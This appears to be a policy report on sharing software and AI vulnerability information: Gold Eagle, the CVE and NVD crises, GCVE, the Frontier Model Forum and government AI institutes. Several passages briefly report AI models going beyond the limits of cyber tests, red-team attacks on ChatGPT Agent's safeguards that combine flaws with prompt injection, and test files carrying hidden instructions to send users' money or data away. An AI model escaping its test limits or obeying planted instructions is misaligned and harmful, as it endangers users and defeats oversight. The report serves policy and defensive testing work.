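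Gold Eagle is a storing hub for software flaws, not for AI incidents or test results. Most of the software is connected to AI only because an AI system found the flaw. Finders can submit reports, anonymously if they wish, through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (Steptoe, *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*). Gold Eagle checks the reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE, where staff work with the software's makers on a repair (Jamison 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*).

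Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the clearinghouse could be useful if it checked reports and sent fixes to everyone affected. She also called a central stock of unfixed flaws a "juicy target" and warned that the CERT Coordination Center, which handles the cases, did not have enough analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months. Automation can remove duplicates, but people still have to persuade software companies to fix their products.

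Critics also questioned why the Treasury is in charge. Large banks were early users of AI for finding flaws, which partly explains the choice, but CISA and the CERT Coordination Center have worked with researchers and software companies for longer. Alex Stamos, a security executive, argued that the government should rebuild CISA instead of recreating its work. His company sells AI security, so he has an interest in a smaller role for government, though others made similar criticisms. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but Geller (2026) reported in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that it was absent from the White House's later AI task force.

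Private groups have started their own hubs. IBM and Red Hat run Lightwell, the Linux Foundation runs Akrites, and the security company Chainguard runs Athena. These give people who report flaws alternatives if Gold Eagle fails, but they also bring back the duplication that a clearinghouse is meant to remove. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects to need a flowchart showing whom to tell about each flaw and in what order.

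Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 Act. At the launch, a senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The official was urging Congress to renew the Act, and so had reason to stress the danger. If the Act expired, the platform could still run and companies could still send reports, but with less legal protection. In November the White House task force discussed how to let operators in banking, energy and emergency services disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences, which is much of what the Act already provides.

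### Who can join from abroad

Foreign companies have better access to these exchanges than foreign governments do. FS-ISAC accepts financial firms from many countries and has run a separate forum for central banks and regulators since 2018, so supervisors can exchange warnings without reading the banks' confidential discussions. AIS admits foreign companies and government partners. The founders of the new telecoms centre are all American operators, and its rules bar all governments from its internal channels.

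Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle, but the order gives foreign governments no part in running it or deciding who receives the results. The order calls for collaboration with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators without mentioning nationality. The launch announcement referred more narrowly to "American critical infrastructure companies", according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. A British hospital that uses the same software as an American one would probably have to wait for a warning from the software's maker or the British government.

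The 2015 Act makes a similar distinction. It protects sharing between private companies, whether or not they are American, but excludes foreign powers, which include foreign governments. An American developer could rely on the Act when sending details of an attack to a British competitor, but not when sending them to the British AI institute. The two countries' institutes could link a pair of MISP servers without new legislation from Congress, but they would need their own agreement on secrecy and permitted use, and the developers whose data they exchanged would want a say in it.

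## The CVE catalogue: dependence on one funder

Even governments that would never share confidential records use the same names for software flaws, taken from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the US government alone has funded since 1999. CVE records are public, so confidentiality matters much less than in other exchanges, and the main danger is that the hub will fail. In April 2025 CVE came within a day of losing its contract. A related American database stayed online but fell tens of thousands of records behind.

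### One name for each flaw

CVE-2017-0144 identifies a Windows flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited in 2017. A hospital's scanning software reports that number when it finds a computer with the flaw. Microsoft put the same number on its patch, and governments put it in their warnings. A program can therefore match the scan result to the patch by the number alone. If every organisation used its own names, somebody would have to work out which names referred to the same flaw, thousands of times a month.

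CISA sponsors the programme, and MITRE runs it under contract. MITRE shares the numbering with hundreds of CVE Numbering Authorities, which NIST describes as an international group of vendors and researchers. Each authority numbers flaws within an agreed scope, often its own products, and writes the records. This spreads the work but lets a company decide, at least at first, whether a reported flaw in its own product should get a number. All the records go into one catalogue under common rules, so CVE is a storing hub even though many organisations issue the numbers.

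### April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April, Yosry Barsoum of MITRE wrote to the CVE Board, the group of specialists that helps manage the programme, to warn that the contract was about to expire. The letter leaked almost immediately. Beardsley (2025), who sat on the Board, recalls in *CVE Marches On* that he heard about it in a dozen chat groups before he saw the email. MITRE confirmed the same day that the funding would lapse on Wednesday.

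According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE planned to keep the website up but would add no new records after 16 April. Barsoum expected harm to national vulnerability databases, makers of security tools, incident response teams and critical infrastructure. The harm would have built up gradually. A scanner would have worked normally on the first day because it already had the old records, but within a month several thousand new flaws would have had no standard name. Numbering authorities with unused numbers could presumably have kept assigning them for a while, but they would have had no central catalogue to publish in.

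Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA used an option to extend the contract late on Tuesday night. On Wednesday, officials from CISA and MITRE assured the Board that the programme would continue. Beardsley understood that the extension would last about eleven months. By then, some of his fellow Board members had launched a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to make the programme independent, and a group in Luxembourg had announced a decentralised numbering scheme called GCVE.

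CISA later denied that money had been the problem. Matt Hartman, then its acting head of cybersecurity, called it "a contract administration issue" that CISA had resolved before any lapse. He may well be right, since the option to extend the contract already existed. The cause made little difference to users, because new records would have stopped whether CISA lacked the money or failed to sign the extension. CISA had also cut its funding for MS-ISAC a month earlier, so people had good reason to take Barsoum's warning seriously.

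### The contract since then

The Board spent months trying to find out how secure the programme's funding was. In May 2025 it was still collecting questions about funding to send to CISA, its minutes show (CVE Board, 2025). In January 2026 a member again asked to see MITRE's contract, and the programme's secretariat again said it could not provide a copy. The minutes also record an assurance that there was no "funding cliff" in March, but members could not check this against the contract (CVE Board, 2026).

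By early March 2026, CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that CVE appeared to have moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. A repeat of April 2025 is therefore less likely, but CVE still depends on one government.

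Congress may make the arrangement more permanent by writing CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill, a proposal described in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In August, officials warned against rules that would make the programme harder to adapt, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A law would make it harder for CISA to abandon CVE, but also harder for anyone else to take over if CISA ran it badly.

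### New funders and a European copy

The CVE Foundation would keep a single catalogue and change who pays for it. *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, a commentary on Energy Central, claims that the Foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over a contract worth about $40 million, but that CISA fought to keep the contract. CISA argues that private bodies have conflicts of interest and put shareholder value ahead of national security. This is a weak objection to a non-profit, which has no shareholders. A stronger objection is that the Foundation might come to rely on donations from the companies whose flaws it recorded.

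The European Union Vulnerability Database, which the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA runs, opened in May 2025, although an EU law had called for it well before the crisis. It gives Europeans their own place to look up flaws, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* points out that it is based on CVE numbers. If MITRE had stopped adding records, the database could have kept the old ones but would have lost its main supply of common names for new flaws. The institute wants other countries to help fund and run a global catalogue, which would protect the catalogue from a change of policy in Washington as long as the other governments kept paying.

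### How GCVE numbers avoid collisions

GCVE lets each member number security flaws and publish records without a central body's approval. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, leads the scheme, and VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System* names CIRCL and the EU as the scheme's funders. GCVE's *Global CVE Allocation System Announced* (2025) presents the scheme, which incorporates CVE numbers, as a complement to CVE.

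Every member, or GCVE Numbering Authority, receives a prefix that no other member has. It then adds a number of its own choice.

| Source | Prefix | Its own number | GCVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | 0 | CVE-2023-40224 | GCVE-0-2023-40224 |
| CIRCL | 1 | 2026-12345 | GCVE-1-2026-12345 |
| VulDB, a vulnerability database | 100 | VDB-305076 | GCVE-100-305076 |

If VulDB also chose 2026-12345, its full number would be GCVE-100-2026-12345, which differs from CIRCL's. GCVE keeps a central directory so that no two members share a prefix, and each member has to avoid using its own numbers twice. Members therefore need the centre only when they join, not each time they find a flaw.

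This makes GCVE a hybrid design, with a central directory and records that stay with their publishers. CIRCL signs the directory cryptographically, so users can check that any copy is genuine. If the directory went offline, existing members could keep issuing numbers and users could find those members through saved copies, but nobody new could join. The centre also has some power, because it decides whether applicants meet the entry criteria.

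### Two numbers for one flaw

Two GCVE members can give the same flaw different numbers, even though each number refers to only one flaw. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in office software to CIRCL, and a customer reports it to the software's maker, which is also a GCVE member. CIRCL and the maker each issue a valid number. A hospital's scanner might then report CIRCL's number while the repair lists the maker's, so the hospital's software could not match the repair to the flaw. CVE also produces duplicates, but its central programme can withdraw one of them.

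GCVE deliberately allows members to publish separate, even conflicting, records of the same flaw. Its *Recommendations and Best Practices for ID Allocation* (2026) rejects a single authoritative number for each flaw, and recommends cross-references between records without requiring them. Members can label their own records as equal to, overlapping with or opposing another. A company therefore cannot hide a flaw by refusing to number it, because another member can publish its own account, but users have to decide whom to believe.

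Without reliable cross-references, users also have to find the duplicates. Among 100,000 records there are about 5 billion possible pairs. Software can check far fewer pairs by comparing only records about the same product, but many records do not identify the product in machine-readable form. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, told Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, that this was true of a "huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records. A central checker could do the matching once for everybody. GCVE does some of this matching in its public database, which combines more than 25 sources, but it claims no authority to settle disagreements. Dulaunoy (2026), in *GCVE*, lists better guidance on duplicates as future work.

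An AI exchange could easily copy the numbering scheme, with one prefix for each developer or AI institute. Duplicate reports would be harder to handle, because AI flaws lack the product and version numbers that help match software flaws. But an exchange with six developers would probably have few enough reports for a person to compare them, so it would have little reason to give up central checking.

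### A hub that stays up and falls behind

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies each CVE record within about an hour of publication. Contractors then add details such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. NIST calls this work enrichment. It matters because a hospital's software can use the product list to check whether the hospital is affected.

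The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains how this work broke down. In February 2024 NIST's enrichment contract lapsed. CISA had also stopped funding the database, after providing nearly $3.8 million the year before, about half of the database's funding. NIST signed a new contract in May, but the new analysts were not fully trained until November. The number of unprocessed records rose from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

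The CVE and NVD crises both began with a contract problem. CVE carried on as before once CISA extended its contract, but the NVD fell further behind even with a new contract, because flaws arrived faster than analysts could process them. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. To do so, it needed to process about 6,200 records a month, but through 2025 it never processed more than 5,000. The Inspector General estimated that even a full, trained team could have processed only about 5,300 a month.

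A backlog is also easier to overlook than a shutdown. One leaked letter alarmed the industry about CVE, and CISA acted within a day. The NVD's decline involved no similar deadline, and from at least March to July 2025 its public dashboard showed inaccurate figures for the records it had received and those it was analysing. An AI exchange that switches to a backup only when its hub goes offline would not be protected against a backlog. It would also need a limit on waiting times and a rule for what happens when the hub exceeds it.

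NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but in April 2026 it stopped trying to enrich every record. It now gives priority to certain groups, such as flaws in critical software, and has moved the older backlog, still unenriched, into a category called "Not Scheduled" (NIST, 2026).

The change came just before a much larger surge. Starks reports that the CVE programme had published over 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. If the two counts are comparable, the rate roughly doubled, from about 8,000 a month to about 16,000. In November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still quoted a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, which was already too low. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the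 security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

At its 2025 pace, NIST would have enriched about 37,000 records by mid-November, leaving more than 60,000 untouched. A few more analysts would not close that gap. Clubic also reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, so it makes sense for NIST to process only some of them, if it can quickly identify the dangerous ones. But the Inspector General examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to be using and judged that NIST had processed 34% of them too slowly, by a standard of one weekday.

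### Which functions had substitutes

| Central function | Substitute | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and publishing records | The EU database, GCVE's database and other copies | Well for existing records |
| Issuing unique numbers | GCVE | The numbers work, but some software cannot yet read them |
| Deciding whether two reports describe one flaw | Voluntary cross-references in GCVE | Poorly, because nobody has to add them |
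| Scoring severity | CISA and the CVE numbering authorities | Well enough to fill most gaps |
| Listing affected products | Commercial databases | There is no other US government source |
| Paying for the catalogue | The CVE Foundation | Untested |

By August 2025 nearly 80% of CVE participants were supplying their own severity scores, and CISA scored most of the rest. NIST worries that companies may understate their own flaws, but gave the Inspector General no evidence of this. The scores are less precise than they look, whoever produces them. When the Inspector General's specialists scored 69 flaws twice, with different people each time, all the component ratings matched for only eight. The overall scores may have agreed more often, since this test required every component rating to match.

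Product lists were much harder to replace. CISA began producing them when the NVD stalled but stopped in December 2024, partly because the work took so long. Even large software companies struggled to write them in NIST's format.

The CVE catalogue's storage was easy to replace because anyone may copy public records. An exchange holding records of unrepaired AI flaws could not allow open copying, so it would have to choose a second host, and get its members' consent to the transfer, before the first host failed.

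## Frontier Model Forum: sharing between competing developers

A developer that tells its rivals about an unrepaired flaw in its own model needs to control what they do with the information, whereas anyone may copy a CVE record. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement to exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has published rules on what they may share and how they may use it, but very little about what they have actually shared. Competition law probably allows more of this exchange than the recent argument over an antitrust exemption suggests. The companies also run the exchange themselves, and all six are American or American-owned, which is a harder weakness to fix.

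### What the companies agreed

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

The Forum began by sharing information that its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic described several jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and OpenAI reported on people misusing its products, the Forum helped alert researchers at the other companies. The Forum's information-sharing agreement can also cover findings that a company would never publish. Members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

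Members may share three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a frontier model, along with details of who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. Bad tax advice from a chatbot would presumably not qualify, even if it misled many people.

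The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information, and the Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses. The examples in the table use a hypothetical case in which one developer has warned the others about a prompt wording that gets its model to help with a cyberattack.

| Permitted use | What a recipient could do with the warning |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Look for the same attackers among its own users |
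| Safe development of models | Create training examples that teach its model to refuse |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if the attack succeeds |
| Model evaluations | Add the wording to its safety tests |
| Safeguards | Build a filter that blocks the attack |
| Safety research | Study why the attack works on several models |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal safety policies |
| Monitoring and detection | Set an alert for similar requests |
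| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own products for the same flaw |

These limits on use, which the Traffic Light Protocol lacks, would forbid a member from, for example, quoting a rival's report to win over the rival's customers. Other breaches would be much harder to detect. A developer that reads about a rival's new capability cannot forget it when planning its own products, and outsiders could not easily tell whether the report had influenced the plan.

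The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It does not explain how these systems work or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

### What outsiders can check

The Forum has not said publicly how many items its members have shared, how that total breaks down by company, or how quickly members fix the flaws they hear about. It also has not said whether data pass through its own systems or go directly between companies, so an outsider cannot classify the exchange as a hub or as peer-to-peer. Its staff probably see at least some of the material, because the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets.

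If the Forum keeps copies of what the companies share, its collection of working jailbreaks would attract attackers, much like Gold Eagle's stock of unfixed software flaws. If it only puts the companies in touch, they could probably keep sharing information without it for a while, but they would have to replace its legal safeguards.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said the exchange had also helped the Forum write guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said they included concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies. It gave no example of one company repairing a flaw because another had warned it.

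The Forum's claims are plausible, since six companies that face the same attackers have good reason to help each other. But the Forum works for the companies whose success it is reporting, and outsiders cannot trace any improvement in a model to a shared warning. Publishing how many warnings led to a fix, and how long the fixes typically took, would be more useful than a count of items shared. These figures would not reveal any attack and probably would not identify any company.

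The weakness found in four companies' coding agents would be a good test of the exchange, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, are all members. The four developers whose models broke out of Irregular's tests are also members. They disclosed the incidents separately but may already have shared information in private. The agreement may not have covered the cause, a supplier's badly configured test environment, because that isn't clearly a flaw in a model, a threat to one or a dangerous capability. Other industries' exchanges would treat a faulty supplier as an obvious reason for a warning, so the Forum could usefully widen its categories.

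The exchange has been slow to grow. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. As of September 2026, its *Publications* page listed no announcement of sharing with either group, or of any new member since May 2024. The Forum may have started a trial without announcing it.

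### Keeping regulators out

The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and it wants lawmakers to ensure that sharing does not trigger a duty to report. Such a duty could discourage sharing. Suppose a law requires developers to notify the authorities within a few days of learning that their model has a dangerous flaw. One company tells the others about a jailbreak, and a second company finds that it works on its own model. The second company must now report a flaw it would not have known about if it had ignored the warning. Its lawyers might advise it to read fewer warnings, and the first company might expect the same trouble and send fewer.

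But the flaw is just as dangerous however the company found it. If companies can discuss serious failures in private without telling a regulator, six competitors may know about a danger unknown to any government. The nine permitted uses do not mention passing another member's report to the authorities. GovAI's concern about how the public learns of incidents would apply even more strongly to an exchange whose contents are confidential.

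Lawmakers could largely address both concerns by tying the duty to report to the flaw or incident itself, regardless of where the company discussed it. Sending a warning to the Forum would neither create a duty to report nor satisfy one. The second company would still have some reason to avoid reading warnings, so the law could give it extra time to report if it found the flaw through an exchange and fixed it promptly. Governments could also receive regular summaries of trends, which American aviation inspectors lacked.

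At a congressional hearing in June 2026, the Forum's Meserole went further than asking for separate channels and called for more information sharing between companies and government instead of new mandates, according to Legis1. Without new mandates, regulators would depend on what companies chose to tell them.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanges of information between competitors are suspect because they can have the same effect without a written agreement. If two developers tell each other their future prices or release dates, each can charge more or take longer without fear of losing customers to the other.

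Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. Sharing a warning about a jailbreak should do well under this test, because the warning contains no information about prices or output and helps every recipient sell a safer product.

Capabilities of concern are more sensitive. A report that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus is important safety information, but competitors can also learn from it how good the model is and perhaps when to expect it. A careful exchange would leave out the release date, and often the model's name, unless the recipient needed them to act. One reason for rivals to use a hub, even when there are only six of them, is that its staff can remove commercial details before anyone at another company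 reads the report, whereas in a peer-to-peer exchange the report goes straight to the recipient. The Forum does not say whether its staff remove such details.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect when Chinese competitors train imitations of their models, a practice called distillation. This is the Forum's best-documented recent use and one of the hardest to classify. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described an Anthropic report that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for distillation.

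Stopping distillation has a safety rationale, since the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but it also protects the companies' revenue from cheaper competitors. Telling one another how to recognise accounts used for distillation is probably safe under antitrust law if each company decides for itself whether to block them. Agreeing to refuse service to particular firms would be riskier, because courts have long been suspicious of boycotts agreed between competitors.

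### The proposed waiver and the slowdown lawsuit

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together so that safety work could catch up. He acknowledged that this could raise antitrust problems and asked the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

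Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development, which would leave customers with worse products for their money. As evidence, they cite Amodei's essay, public support for it from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis the same day, and a July statement by senior employees about the pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. The companies had not commented when Huamani's report appeared.

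The plaintiffs will need to show more than this to prove an illegal agreement, because executives who praise an idea in public have not necessarily committed their companies to it. If they did commit, a good motive might not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. Companies that agreed to delay new models would face a similar difficulty, since the purpose of the agreement would be to make them compete less on speed. A company that warns a rival about a jailbreak is not agreeing to compete less, so it doesn't need to defend a loss of competition on safety grounds.

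For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to create an exemption, and the most common view was that existing law would be enough with some guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The group was small and the Chamber did not attribute the answers, but it was asking about a much harder case than sharing flaws. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

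Others suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one, because the companies could use it to collude. A broad waiver seems a poor idea, since it could cover talks about release dates as well as dangerous flaws.

A business review letter is a better remedy for the exchange of safety data. In such a letter, the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a plan that a company has described. The companies could submit the Forum's three categories and nine uses and find out which parts worry the department. The letter would not stop a private lawsuit like the one in California, and neither a letter nor an American waiver would bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia. An international exchange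 would therefore need advice from several authorities.

The lawsuit could still harm the Forum's exchange, though it concerns something else. Lawyers may become wary of any contact between rival safety teams, and plaintiffs may ask the court for records of it. Developers can reduce both risks by discussing flaws and the pace of development in separate meetings with different staff. Recording what each company shared and why would also help.

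### A standards body without a supervisor

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

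Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the planned body is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. But FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that approves its rules. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it after a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. As the reports describe it, the companies would regulate themselves through the new body without a government supervisor, and nobody has said how it would enforce its standards.

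Li (2026) says in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up AI safety organisation*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, that Meta and many open-source developers would probably not face the first evaluations. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. They would avoid some work for now, but the three founders could meanwhile decide which models count as "frontier" and what tests they must pass. If the standards required outside audits, Google could easily pay for them, but the cost could keep a small competitor out of the market. The founders could also define a reportable incident narrowly enough to exclude their own most embarrassing failures.

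There is some evidence for this concern. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that large companies previewed an unpublished White House framework for reviewing frontier models, while open-source developers were largely left out. If the largest companies helped shape both the government's rules and the industry's, smaller rivals would have nowhere else to object.

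The founders can fairly reply that useful standards require knowledge that few others have. The Forum makes the same argument for its own membership, saying its six companies are at the frontier and most directly engaged in building defences. This is persuasive for unreleased models, which outsiders cannot examine unless the developer lets them. It is weaker for jailbreaks and incidents, because independent researchers find many jailbreaks and businesses that use AI see many incidents. Testing companies and AI institutes also know things that developers don't, as Irregular showed when it connected the four break-ins.

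Developers' knowledge justifies giving them some board seats, but not every seat. This also applies to the Forum, whose board consists of its members' representatives. A few independent directors with access to the shared records could check whether the companies had ignored warnings or kept the exchange too narrow, without making the reported flaws public. According to Li, someone with experience of the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to respond to public worry. The directors' access would make it easier to tell whether that had happened.

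### Outside the American group

Developers in other countries, including Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and all Chinese developers, are not members of the Frontier Model Forum. Neither is SpaceXAI, which is American. The Forum's *Membership* page requires members to be able to develop and deploy frontier systems at scale, to be committed to safety and to be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. None of these requirements concerns nationality, so Mistral or Cohere could join if the Forum judged them capable enough.

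Chinese companies would find it much harder to take part in this sharing. The Forum is helping members detect some Chinese companies that they accuse of copying their models, and members are unlikely to give those companies access to the jailbreaks they have found. The US government would also probably object if an American developer sent a Chinese rival a detailed report on an unreleased model's skill at cyberattacks.

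The absence of Chinese developers from the Forum leaves a large gap. A jailbreak that works on several American models may also work on Chinese ones, and Chinese developers that never hear about it cannot fix it. American companies also miss whatever Chinese developers have learned. Users outside China are at risk too, because several Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A witness at the June hearing accepted that open-weight models were only a few months behind the frontier. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil that runs a Chinese model would get no warning through the Forum.

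Open-weight models also need different rules for disclosure. A company that runs its model on its own servers can fix a flaw before telling the public. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, so a detailed warning may help attackers for years. An international exchange would have to send the full details of an attack to the developer and give the model's users only the advice they need to protect themselves.

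Chinese and American developers could begin by sharing information about attacks that are already public and the defences that have worked against them. This would reveal little, and each side could see whether the other contributed anything useful before it shared a flaw that had not been fixed.

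## Government AI institutes: sharing test results in a network and in pairs

Some governments test unreleased models themselves, so they do not need to learn about them from the Frontier Model Forum. Their AI institutes belong to a network that compares testing methods, but the most sensitive results stay with the developer and one or two governments. In September 2026 the White House asked two American developers to withhold new models from British testers, which cut off the United States' closest testing partner for more than two weeks.

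### How a test produces data

A test usually starts with a voluntary agreement between a developer and an institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The newer agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may also supply versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can measure capabilities that the usual safeguards would block.

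OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two such collaborations. In one, which began in May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tried to bypass the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. It also switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. The testers reported an attack, OpenAI strengthened the safeguard, and the testers tried again. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week until August and reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

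CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for making an AI agent obey a stranger's instructions. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let someone control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

A test can produce a score, a working attack, a method other testers could reuse, and knowledge of how the developer's defences work. It can also cause an incident. On 3 August 2026 the British institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of a cyber test.

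In its account, OpenAI describes access and repairs in detail but does not explain whether either institute may tell a third government what it found. A developer would be rash to open up its safeguards without limiting such sharing, and an institute that cannot demand access has little choice but to accept those limits.

### A network without a central store

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its founding members were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according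 to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network seems to have no secretariat of its own and no shared store of test results. If Britain stopped coordinating it, the members would lose meetings and momentum but probably no data.

The British government attributed the change of focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The US government has been more open about its aims. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI says it wants the network's technical practices to "reflect American values" and will keep advocating US interests there. Other members presumably pursue their own interests too, but they have less leverage because most leading developers are American.

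In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide for testers, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers tests that software can grade, but not attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will pay particular attention to agents next. Starting with the simplest tests makes sense, but the guide does not yet help with the work that the British and American institutes did for OpenAI.

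### Three joint exercises

The members have tested models together three times.

| Date | Who ran the tests | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore | One model on mathematics, reading and general knowledge, the last in 14 languages |
| Early 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages, and their hacking skills |
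| Mid-2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office for cybersecurity | AI agents, in nine languages for fraud and data leaks |

In their first exercise, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran three public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model anyone could download. The network acknowledged that two of the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model. The members wanted to practise working together, and their experts met weekly to coordinate the tests and analysis.

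In the second exercise, the British institute ran the hacking tests and colleagues in other countries studied the records with Inspect, the British testing software. Japan used some of the data to compare performance in Japanese and English, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages*.

The third exercise was the largest. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages and sent the results to the other institutes for marking. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else.

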